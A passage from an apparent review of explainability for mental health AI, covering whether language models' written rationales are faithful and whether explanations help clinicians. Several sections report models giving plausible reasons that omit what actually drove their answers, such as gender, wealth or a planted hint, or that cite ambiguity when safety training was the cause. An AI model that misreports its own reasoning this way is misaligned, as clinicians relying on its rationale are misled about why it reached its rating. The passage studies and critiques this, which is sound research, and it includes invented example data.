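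In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) propose a similar design for clinics. They argue that a SHAP plot is just more data to interpret in a 15-minute consultation, and that a language model should translate it into a short narrative, with support from clinical guidelines. They describe one existing system that does this for suicide risk in clinical notes. Their complaint about SHAP plots is fair, but they also claim that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's logic "transparent by design". The paper reports no experiments, and the tests below give good reason to doubt that claim.

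Not all studies of risk ratings examine the models' reasons. Holley and colleagues, for example, measured agreement, speed and cost. Their combined GPT models matched the clinicians' exact risk level for 65.6% of the 125 invented journal entries, compared with about 30% expected by chance. The models rated 31 entries as "no risk", while the clinicians rated 55 that way. Written reasons might have suggested why some of the models' ratings differed from the clinicians', but researchers would have had to test whether those reasons were faithful.

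### Changing one detail in a note

The basic test of a written reason is to change one detail of the input, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reason mentions that detail. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the other candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

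A mental health service could run the same test on a risk model with an invented note:

> A 41-year-old man, who separated in March, sleeps about three hours a night. He says the children would be better off without him. He lives alone and denies any plan.

The second version of the note has "woman" and "her" in place of "man" and "him". Two more versions keep the man but leave out either the separation or the sentence about the children. The service runs each version 100 times, because two single ratings could differ by chance. These are made-up results:

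| Change to the note | Rated high risk | Effect on the rating | Reasons mentioning this detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | | |
| Man becomes woman | 35% | 0.127 | 0% |
| No separation | 58% | 0.001 | 90% |
| No sentence about the children | 20% | 0.335 | 95% |

The model's written reasons correctly identify the children as important to the rating, which changes a lot when the sentence about them is removed. The reasons overstate the importance of the separation, which barely affects the rating, and they omit the effect of gender.

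The effect column uses the same measure as Matton and colleagues, the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ P′(rating) × ln [ P′(rating) ÷ P(rating) ]

P is how often the model gives each rating to the original note, and P′ is how often it gives that rating to the edited one. The sum runs over the possible ratings, here "high" and "not high", and is zero if nothing changes. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and how often the reasons mention each detail. In this example it is about 0.19, where 1 would mean that the reasons mention details in proportion to their effects. (The published method also counts the reasons given for the edited versions, and it pools information across questions to reduce noise.)

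A rating can be fair even when the written reason for it is unfaithful. Men die by suicide more often than women in most countries, so there might be some statistical basis for rating the man higher. But a clinician can't question that basis if the reason leaves it out. The service could test ethnicity in the same way, for example by changing "white British" to "Black Caribbean". Changing the patient's name instead would isolate ethnicity less well, because a name can also suggest age or class.

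### Scores on bias and medical questions

Matton and colleagues applied their method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. A second language model listed the details in each question and wrote the edited versions. The brackets show 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
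| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to say which model is most faithful. A model can also score fairly high even when its explanations leave out something important. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on a bias question that asked which of two volunteers, a rich man or a low-income man, was incompetent. Wealth had a substantial effect on its answers, but its explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time.

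On the same question, both GPT models nearly always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed mention of the men's wealth, the models often picked one of them, so the ambiguity can't have been the whole reason. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages answers about social groups. A risk model could conceivably do the same, giving a clinical reason for a cautious rating that came from its safety training.

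The medical example closest to psychiatry concerns a 19-year-old cheerleader who collapses, insists that she is fat and refuses food. Claude had to choose the best long-term treatment. Its answers depended most on her mental state on arrival (an effect of 0.32), which never appeared in its explanations. The explanations nearly always included her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10), which had much less effect. A psychiatrist might find such an explanation reasonable and still be wrong about which details influenced the answer.

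### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Later researchers turned this into a standard test. They plant a hint, select the cases where it changes the answer, and count how often the model acknowledges it.

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open models, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 general knowledge and science questions, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so some reasoning models acknowledge hints more often than the first two results suggested.

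These rates depend on how researchers classify cases and which text they read. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may omit it simply because they are shorter. Either way, a hospital that stores only the final answer loses the more informative text.

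Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, planted hints in 100 medical exam questions. When they added a line naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A subtler cue, in which the correct answers to the example questions were always in position B, had little effect. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates may be out of date.

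Clinical text often contains hints. A referral letter might end with "I consider her low risk", and a model could base its rating on that opinion while its rationale lists only her supportive sister and her denial of a plan. The clinician would then think that the letter writer and the model had reached the same conclusion independently. Running the model again without that sentence would show whether it had affected the rating.

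Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and produce a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### Deleting the facts that a model cites

Other researchers delete the facts a model cites and see whether its answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues found that only about 10% of the reasoning steps passed this test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing one of these concepts changed the answer in 23.3% of cases. The figure was 19.2% for symptoms, which make up much of a psychiatric note.

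The deletion test is too strict for these figures to show that most stated reasons had no effect on the rating. A patient with a detailed plan, a recent attempt and a farewell letter should still get a high rating if any one of these is deleted from the note. Each would therefore fail the test, even though it is a good reason for the rating. Occlusion has the same problem when a point appears twice in a text.

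In the study by Bolla and colleagues, 21% of the cited concepts passed the test when the models answered correctly, compared with 40% when they answered incorrectly. The researchers suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts. But easy questions tend to contain several clues pointing the same way, so losing one makes little difference. This may also explain the gap, since the scores were lowest on the easy questions.

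The test can also overstate a model's faithfulness, because it counts any changed answer, even one caused by random variation between runs. In the study's worked example, one of the concepts that passed was "DiGeorge syndrome", the model's own diagnosis. The term doesn't appear in the case as printed, so it isn't clear what the software removed.

Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that deleting steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but they compare the rate of improvement among wrong answers with the rate of harm among right ones, and these groups differ greatly in size. ChatGPT, for example, originally got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Its accuracy fell by two points after the deletions, which suggests that they harmed more answers than they improved.

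The stated reasons are also unstable. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times. Depending on the model, the answers were 73% to 96% consistent, but the lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Some of the low overlap may be due to differences in wording. Still, a clinician who ran the same note twice could well get the same rating with two different sets of reasons.

Most of these tests use exam questions with one correct option, which is a different task from rating risk. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and says the study by Afolabi and colleagues comes closest to filling it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness varies with the model, the task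 and the type of explanation, so a good result on exam questions may not hold for crisis chats.

### What a clinician can do with a rationale

The best argument for written reasons is that they can help a clinician even if they don't show why the model gave its rating. A clinician can check a statement such as "She has no previous attempts" against the record. If the record contains an overdose from 2019, the written reason has exposed an error that a score alone would have hidden. A written reason can also remind the clinician to ask about a detail such as the patient's dog.

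Checking the claims in a rationale won't show a clinician what it leaves out. Accurate sentences about sleep, work and family may distract from an omitted fact that mattered more. The only way to catch such an omission is to read the patient's own words, which takes up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

Clinicians can also ask a GPT model follow-up questions, which they can't do with a bar chart. But if someone asks "Why moderate and not high?", the model generates a new answer to fit the conversation. The original rating may not have involved any comparison with "high". The answer can be a good argument about the patient, but as evidence of why the model gave its rating, it has the same weaknesses as the first rationale.

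Running the model again is a better way to test its rationale. If the dog is given as the decisive factor, the rating should fall when the sentence about the dog is removed. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers change the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. It also suggests training models to pass such tests, which might eventually make their reasons more reliable. In the meantime, software could run the test automatically and show the result next to the rationale: "Without the sentence about the dog, 7 of 10 ratings were still moderate."

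Few readers will think to ask whether a well-written rationale shows why the model gave its rating. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that people find models' explanations of themselves convincing, though it remains unclear whether those explanations describe the models' behaviour. Language models learn from text in which people give reasons, so they produce sentences that sound like reasons whether the rating is right or wrong. A clinician who has learned to trust colleagues who write clear, specific notes will probably trust a model that writes the same way.

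## Which explanations do mental health clinicians prefer?

In interviews, clinicians mostly ask to see the model's confidence and the few facts about a patient that raised the score. Mental health clinicians also want to see the patient's own words. Clinicians who were shown several explanation formats for one psychosis risk model rated sentences and short narratives well above charts of single words. Like other human ratings of explanations, these ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

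### An early list from intensive and emergency care

In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They described an unexpected alarm, such as a warning of imminent cardiac arrest, and asked each clinician what they would want to know about it.

The clinicians saw an explanation largely as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know how certain the model was and which variables contributed to the alarm, so that they could compare those variables with their own judgement. They could accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they understood where it tended to fail. They liked examples of similar patients when working out a diagnosis, but not when they had only minutes to act.

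Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should suit the task, help the clinician decide what to do next, and change when the prediction changes. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, does not help if staff would do the same thing at any age. This standard is hard to meet for suicide risk, because treatment cannot change some of the strongest predictors, such as sex.

The ten clinicians already knew about machine learning tools, and their scenarios involved vital signs and triage reports. Everyone on a ward understands a falling heart rate in much the same way, but they have to interpret a sentence about giving away a dog.

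### What mental health clinicians ask for

In *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, 43% of clinicians were interested in AI support for assessing depression, 33% were not, and 23% felt they knew too little to decide.

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on four invented patients. The model used questionnaire answers and background details to choose between treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. To show uncertainty, the software ran the model 100 times with random parts switched off and drew the spread of the resulting probabilities as a shape. The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. They liked seeing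 reasons for and against each treatment, based on questionnaire scores they already used.

One of the invented patients puzzled the psychologists because all his questionnaire scores were low. The explanation highlighted his "yes" to a question about having a phobia, which several of them had overlooked. An explanation like this can help someone who knows nothing about the model because it directs them to a fact in the record.

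All five psychologists wanted the patients' free text, which the model didn't use. One called it "where we get the most information", and another described applicants whose scores suggest a clear case of depression until someone reads what they wrote. This is a good reason to build models that read text, but it leaves open how those models' predictions should be explained. The psychologists also wanted to know why a background detail mattered when it appeared among the reasons, and one complained that the display "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". That request is harder to meet, because the model had learned only correlations, which don't explain why a detail matters.

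Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, followed a team in the Netherlands that was building a model to predict psychiatric inpatients' suicide risk over the next month. Clinicians told the team that they needed to know why a score was high in order to trust it, account for their decisions and plan treatment. The developers summed this up as "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason." Hummel and colleagues heard these views from the developers and didn't interview the clinicians.

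Some clinicians prefer explanations that agree with what they already think. A senior doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of hospital staff outside mental health, chose one format because "it fits with my ground truth". A review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, describes doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric decision aid partly because it never surprised them. But the explanation of the phobia case was useful because it surprised people. An HIV clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would probably open an explanation only when disagreeing with the model. If that is common, researchers should test formats mainly on cases where clinicians disagree with the model.

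Explanations may also matter less to clinicians than developers assume. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 healthcare professionals, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. They still wanted explanations, but evidently not in place of proof that the model works.

The right amount of detail in an explanation depends on the task, so a single display is unlikely to suit both triage and monitoring. *Artificial intelligence as decision support for adolescent depression and anxiety* argues that someone doing triage needs a few reliable reasons for seeing one patient first, while someone monitoring a patient needs to know whether a change is a real deterioration or a normal fluctuation.

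### How CHiRPE turns an interview into an explanation

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, worked with clinicians on new ways to present SHAP values. Their system reads transcripts of a structured interview that clinicians use to identify people at "clinical high risk", meaning that they have milder symptoms of the kind that can precede psychosis. It works in six steps:

1. Software matches the interviewer's questions to a standard list and divides the transcript into 15 symptoms, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt.
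2. A language model, Mistral-7B, rewrites each part as a paragraph in the third person and then revises its draft.
3. A BERT classifier labels each rewritten part "high risk" or "healthy".
4. The majority of these labels decides the label for the whole interview.
5. The software calculates SHAP values for the words and averages them by sentence or by symptom.
6. A second language model, Qwen3-4B, writes a narrative of up to three sentences about an influential symptom and picks a quotation from the transcript.

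The data were 943 interviews (944 in the abstract) with 581 people aged 12 to 30, from 24 sites in several countries. All three versions of BERT were right more than 90% of the time, but 83.6% of the interviews were with high-risk people, so a program that labelled everyone "high risk" would have been right about 84% of the time.

The results for healthy people are more informative. One version, ClinicalBERT, correctly labelled 81% of them, compared with 40% when it processed the transcripts without the first two steps. Its sensitivity fell only slightly, from 96% to 93%. This is an improvement, but a clinic would mostly need to distinguish high-risk patients from other distressed patients, which is probably harder. The labels also recorded each person's current status, not who went on to develop psychosis.

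### What the 28 experts preferred

Psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated seven formats in a ten-minute questionnaire, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Mean rating |
| --- | --- |
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript or summary with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Narratives for several symptoms | 4.21 |
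| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly disliked the two standard SHAP displays, which is understandable because a word chart can mislead on a phrase like "not hopeless". The order at the top of the table is much less certain. Fong and colleagues highlight the combination of chart and narrative, but they found no significant differences among the four highest-rated formats. A service could reasonably choose the plain sentences, which don't need a second language model.

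The experts also rated how well each format matched their clinical reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The chart with a narrative averaged 6.0 and the word chart 2.0, but these ratings seem to come from only five people. The table of results is marked "n = 5", and all its averages are multiples of 0.2, which is what five raters would produce.

These ratings don't show whether the experts understood the model. The questionnaire asked them to consider whether they understood why the model had made its decision, but didn't check whether their understanding was correct. One expert commented that it was unclear whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. The study also didn't test whether any format led to better decisions or helped the experts notice errors.

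The questionnaire's introduction was promotional. It called the system "very exciting", said it was more than 90% accurate and invited the experts to join the paper as clinical advisors. This may have raised the ratings overall, but it can hardly explain a two-point gap between formats.

A more serious problem is that the formats differed in content as well as presentation. A narrative describes the patient's experience and quotes the patient, so a clinician would probably find it interesting even without a model. The researchers could have tested this by including a narrative about a symptom that barely affected the classifier's output. If the experts had rated it just as highly, that would have shown they were responding to the description of the patient rather than to an explanation of the model.

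### How the explanation can depart from the patient's words

In CHiRPE, SHAP assigns values to words that Mistral wrote, which the patient may never have said. The paper's example of an influential sentence is about guilt: "They admit to constantly dwelling on past problems, which significantly impact their daily life." In the quotation from the same interview, the problem "affects little things in life". The patient may have described worse effects elsewhere, but "admit" and "significantly" are a summariser's words, and either could affect the classifier's prediction.

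Summarising the transcript may not be necessary. BERT reached an accuracy of 91.8% when the transcript was only divided by symptom, compared with 91.2% when Mistral also summarised each part. Fong and colleagues keep the summaries because they are shorter and more efficient to process. Without them, SHAP could highlight what was said in the interview, which is closer to what the Danish psychologists wanted.

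The narrative can introduce errors of its own. An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source. If a narrative contains three statements and the errors are independent, about one narrative in five would have at least one contradiction (1 − 0.9324³ = 0.19). This is a rough estimate because the check can also make mistakes. The check compares the narratives only with their source, so it doesn't measure whether they are faithful to the classifier.

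The system shows the clinician the sentence with the highest average contribution towards "high risk". If this is an average per word, the system can choose a short sentence over a long one that contributed more in total. For example, a five-word sentence with a total contribution of 0.10 scores 0.02, while a 30-word sentence with a total of 0.30 scores only 0.01. The system is also designed to select a sentence that supports the "high risk" label, so it leaves out the reasons against the label, although the Danish psychologists found such reasons useful.

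### Explanations built on the Columbia scale

Another approach is to make the model follow a procedure that clinicians already know. Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, did this with six items based on the Columbia scale, which the German helpline researchers also used. The items range from a wish to be dead to an aborted attempt. The model compares the embedding of a Reddit post with the embedding of each item, and counts the item as present if

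similarity(post, item) ≥ threshold for that item

A fixed rule then gives the label. The first item alone means "indication", the first two mean "ideation", the first five mean "behavior" and all six mean "attempt". Training adjusts the thresholds. To explain a label, the software divides the post into passages of up to three sentences and marks each passage with the items it matches.

Suppose the invented patient's sentence "They'd all cope better without me" has a similarity of 0.55 to "wish to be dead" and 0.40 to "non-specific active suicidal thoughts", and the threshold for both is 0.5. The label is then "indication", and the clinician sees "wish to be dead" next to that sentence. If she thinks feeling like a burden is different from wanting to die, she knows which step she disagrees with and can ask the patient about it.

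The explanation is limited to the six items and doesn't show why the similarity was 0.55. Negation is still a problem, since "I have never wished to be dead" could well match the first item. In their own review, the researchers found that the models had trouble telling casual remarks, such as a Reddit user's comment about wanting to kill themselves out of boredom in class, from serious ones.

The rule also combines items that are increasing levels of severity on the real scale. For "behavior", it requires both the third item, suicidal thoughts without intent to act, and the fifth, a plan and intent. Taken literally, these can't both be true at the same time.

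Experts found these explanations beneficial 70% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary ones, which used attention to highlight words. But the experts had helped to build the dataset. Roy and colleagues had also told them that people wrote the new explanations and language models produced the others, when models had produced both. Roy and colleagues say they did this to control for bias, but it could easily have biased the experts in favour of the new method. The comparison is weak evidence that clinicians prefer explanations based on the scale.

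### Does the model reason like a clinician, or only look as if it does?

The Reddit model applies a fixed rule to the six items to produce its label. If the software changes "wish to be dead" from yes to no, the rule no longer gives "indication". The Danish model similarly combines each questionnaire's answers into a score, then predicts the treatment from those scores and the background details. Both explanations use clinical terms for quantities the models actually calculate, so the models' own calculations at least partly resemble clinical reasoning.

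CHiRPE processes the interview symptom by symptom, so a chart of symptoms reflects part of its structure, but the final label is a majority vote. If 12 parts of an interview are labelled "high risk" and 3 "healthy", removing a high-risk part about guilt leaves 11 to 3 and the same final label. A narrative about guilt might still read like the reason for that label. Clinicians don't decide by majority, since one sufficiently severe symptom can be enough to put a person at high risk. The narrative sounds clinical because Qwen3-4B was prompted to write as an expert clinical interviewer.

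Clinical names can also be misleading. The Dutch team had no direct measure of the quality of the therapeutic relationship, so it used the number of primary practitioners a patient had during a hospital stay, which the developers recognised was a poor substitute. If a display gave "poor therapeutic relationship" as a reason, it would sound clinically sensible but would be based only on a count of staff. "Four primary practitioners during this admission" would be more accurate, though less appealing.

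### How rarely researchers ask people at all

Pendse and colleagues repeat the claim that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test explanations with people. The claim comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read those 253 papers and found that 128 (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people.

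The arithmetic is correct, but 0.7% is a minimum because the second search could only find papers that used certain words close together. For example, the CHiRPE abstract says that 28 clinical experts evaluated the formats, but it contains none of the required phrases, so this method would count it as a paper without a human study.

Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five tested their methods with users. The share probably depends heavily on which papers are counted, but both reviews suggest that most researchers who call a method explainable don't test it on anyone.

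Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many used students instead of the intended users. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. By these standards, 28 clinical experts is a good sample, although the main question they answered was similar to that one.

Patients have had even less say than clinicians. According to Pendse and colleagues, work on explaining AI in mental health has mostly served clinicians rather than people in distress. Fong and colleagues plan to include patients' views in the next version of CHiRPE to improve how it sorts what patients say into symptoms.

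## Do explanations raise clinicians' trust, and do they improve decisions?

Explanations often raise clinicians' reported trust in a model, but there is less evidence that they improve decisions, and most of it comes from studies of medical images. In several studies, explanations made people more willing to follow advice whether it was right or wrong, which helps if the model is usually right but does harm otherwise. Preference ratings, such as those Fong and colleagues collected for CHiRPE, can't show whether explanations improve decisions because they don't measure what clinicians would do with the advice.

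### Measuring trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers usually measure trust by asking about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions from earlier studies, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" One study asked people whether an application "enhances my trust in AI predictions". To answer, they had to guess how much they would have trusted the predictions without it. It is better to compare trust ratings collected with and without the explanation.

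Reliance is how people use a model's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counted how often participants chose to use a model's predictions and separately measured their stated willingness to rely on it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants read 21 fictional cases with a language model's recommendations, accepted or rejected each one, and separately rated their trust.

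To measure accuracy, researchers need cases with a known answer. If clinicians also give their own answer before seeing the advice, two more rates can be calculated:

adoption of correct advice = cases where the clinician switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the clinician was wrong and the model right

resistance to incorrect advice = cases where the clinician keeps the right answer ÷ cases where the clinician was right and the model wrong

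*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both rates for 46 physicians. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. They adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. These averages hide a large difference between answers with and without a supporting citation:

| Model's answer | Correct advice adopted | Incorrect advice resisted |
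| --- | --- | --- |
| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

The physicians seem to have treated a citation as a sign that the answer was right. But the cases with citations may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

Neither rate includes cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake, which Rosenbacke (2025) calls "false confirmation" errors. The clinician's answer doesn't change, so a study that counts only changed answers would miss them. But the model's agreement might make the clinician feel sure enough not to ask the patient another question.

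### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a model advises on whether each of 100 patients needs an assessment today, and is right about 80 of them. Clinicians accept 70% of its advice without explanations and 85% with them. In both cases, they are as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice. Because the advice is either yes or no, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
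| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 62 | 71 |

Decisions improve, but the clinicians catch half as many of the model's errors. If a is the share of advice they accept, then

correct decisions = 80a + 20(1 − a) = 20 + 60a

so any increase in acceptance improves the total, up to 80 if they accept everything. A memo telling staff to follow the model more often could have had the same effect. The explanations have not helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

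If explanations had helped clinicians tell right advice from wrong, clinicians might have accepted, for example, 95% of the right advice but only 50% of the wrong advice. Over 100 cases, they would then make 76 + 10 = 86 correct decisions, compared with 80 for the model alone. To beat the model, clinicians have to reject more pieces of wrong advice than of right advice, which is difficult when right advice is four times as common.

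The benefit of greater acceptance also disappears when most of the advice is wrong, as it is with suicide risk flags. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients described earlier, the model raised 107 flags, of which 8 were correct. Clinicians who accepted 70% of the flags would be right about 35 of the 107, while those who accepted 85% would be right about only 22. The clinicians who accepted more flags would, however, act on slightly more of the 8 correct ones (6.8 on average instead of 5.6). Counting correct decisions gives a missed patient and an unnecessary assessment equal weight, which few clinicians would accept.

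### The 2024 review of trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, searched two databases in March 2023, screened 778 records, and found only 10 studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations raised trust, three found no effect or reached no conclusion, and two found that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation. Seven of the studies used models that analysed medical images, and the other three used models that analysed tabular data. None of the models analysed text, and none of the studies was about mental health.

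Five of the ten studies in the review found increased trust, which is half, not the majority the review claims, and some of those five are weak. The largest of the five surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who saw a model's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This is only a correlation, and physicians who like AI may rate everything about it highly. In another study, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but this is their own estimate of the effect. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

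Two of the studies are more useful here because they also looked at decisions. In one, 223 physicians reviewed X-rays with or without annotations that served as explanations. The annotations had no meaningful effect on the physicians' confidence in their diagnoses. Emergency and internal medicine physicians diagnosed more accurately with them (p = 0.042), but radiologists did not. This improvement is only just significant, but it suggests that an explanation can improve clinicians' decisions without raising their confidence.

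In the other study, 41 physicians and pharmacists answered questions about chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. The example of 100 cases shows the same pattern.

### What newer reviews add

A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports more positive results. Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and had mixed effects in 7. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and 4 found no significant change.

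These figures probably overstate the effect of the explanations. For example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when it was "AI-assisted" and included explanations. If the comparison was with unassisted diagnosis, the AI's advice alone could account for the whole gain. To measure the effect of explanations, researchers have to compare the same advice with and without them. Explanations of images may also be easier to check than explanations of text, because a radiologist can see whether a highlighted area overlaps a tumour.

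*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice often made diagnoses worse, but two studies found that participants agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people were also less likely to follow it. Real clinicians, unlike those in the example, therefore have some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but it is unclear how much explanations add to that ability.

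Good AI advice does not always improve clinicians' decisions either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. In another experiment, deliberately biased models made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm.

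### The antidepressant experiment

One of the most detailed experiments in mental health is about choosing an antidepressant. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 US clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 descriptions of patients with depression, all variations on five invented patients, and chose a drug for each. Each description mentioned a previous antidepressant that had not worked and a medical condition that made some drugs less suitable.

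Five of the descriptions came without a recommendation, as a baseline. The other 12 came with a list of five drugs and a recommendation to choose the top one, which was correct eight times and incorrect four times. The researchers wrote these recommendations themselves to control the errors, but labelled each as coming from a different model so that participants wouldn't form a view of one model's accuracy.

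The 12 recommendations were divided equally among four types of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes
- a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as favouring sedating drugs for someone with insomnia.

Five senior experts had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as the worst choice (0), a fair choice (0.5) or the best choice (1). A clinician's score for each choice was the experts' most common score for that drug. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the experts, not whether a patient got better.

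Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them. Correct recommendations raised the average to 0.384, though this was not a significant change from the baseline. Incorrect ones significantly lowered it to 0.299. Because correct recommendations were twice as common, the gain and the loss cancelled out. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the recommended drug.

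| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Jacobs and colleagues emphasise the score of 0.262, the only one in the table significantly below the baseline of 0.357, and conclude that such explanations can make overreliance worse. But the baseline had no recommendation, so this comparison combines the effect of bad advice with the effect of explaining it. A fairer comparison is with the same bad advice without an explanation, which scored 0.298, not significantly different from 0.262. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice does harm and that explanations can't be relied on to prevent it, but only weak evidence that a list of features adds to the harm. That possibility still deserves a follow-up, because a list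 of influential features is very close to what a SHAP chart shows.

Clinicians' opinions of the recommendations poorly reflected how they used them. Their average confidence in their choices was between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether they saw correct recommendations, incorrect ones or none. They rated incorrect recommendations only slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52).

Clinicians who called themselves "extremely familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were "not familiar at all". Yet clinicians with more familiarity rated the recommendations as more useful (r = 0.32). They were also more confident in their choices (r = 0.13) but less accurate (r = −0.19). Asking clinicians only how useful the recommendations were would not have revealed that the most familiar group rarely followed them.

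Careless answering may explain some of this. Picking at random from 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, close to the 5% match rate in the most familiar group. The team recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant with a $20 gift card.

### Recent studies with mental health professionals

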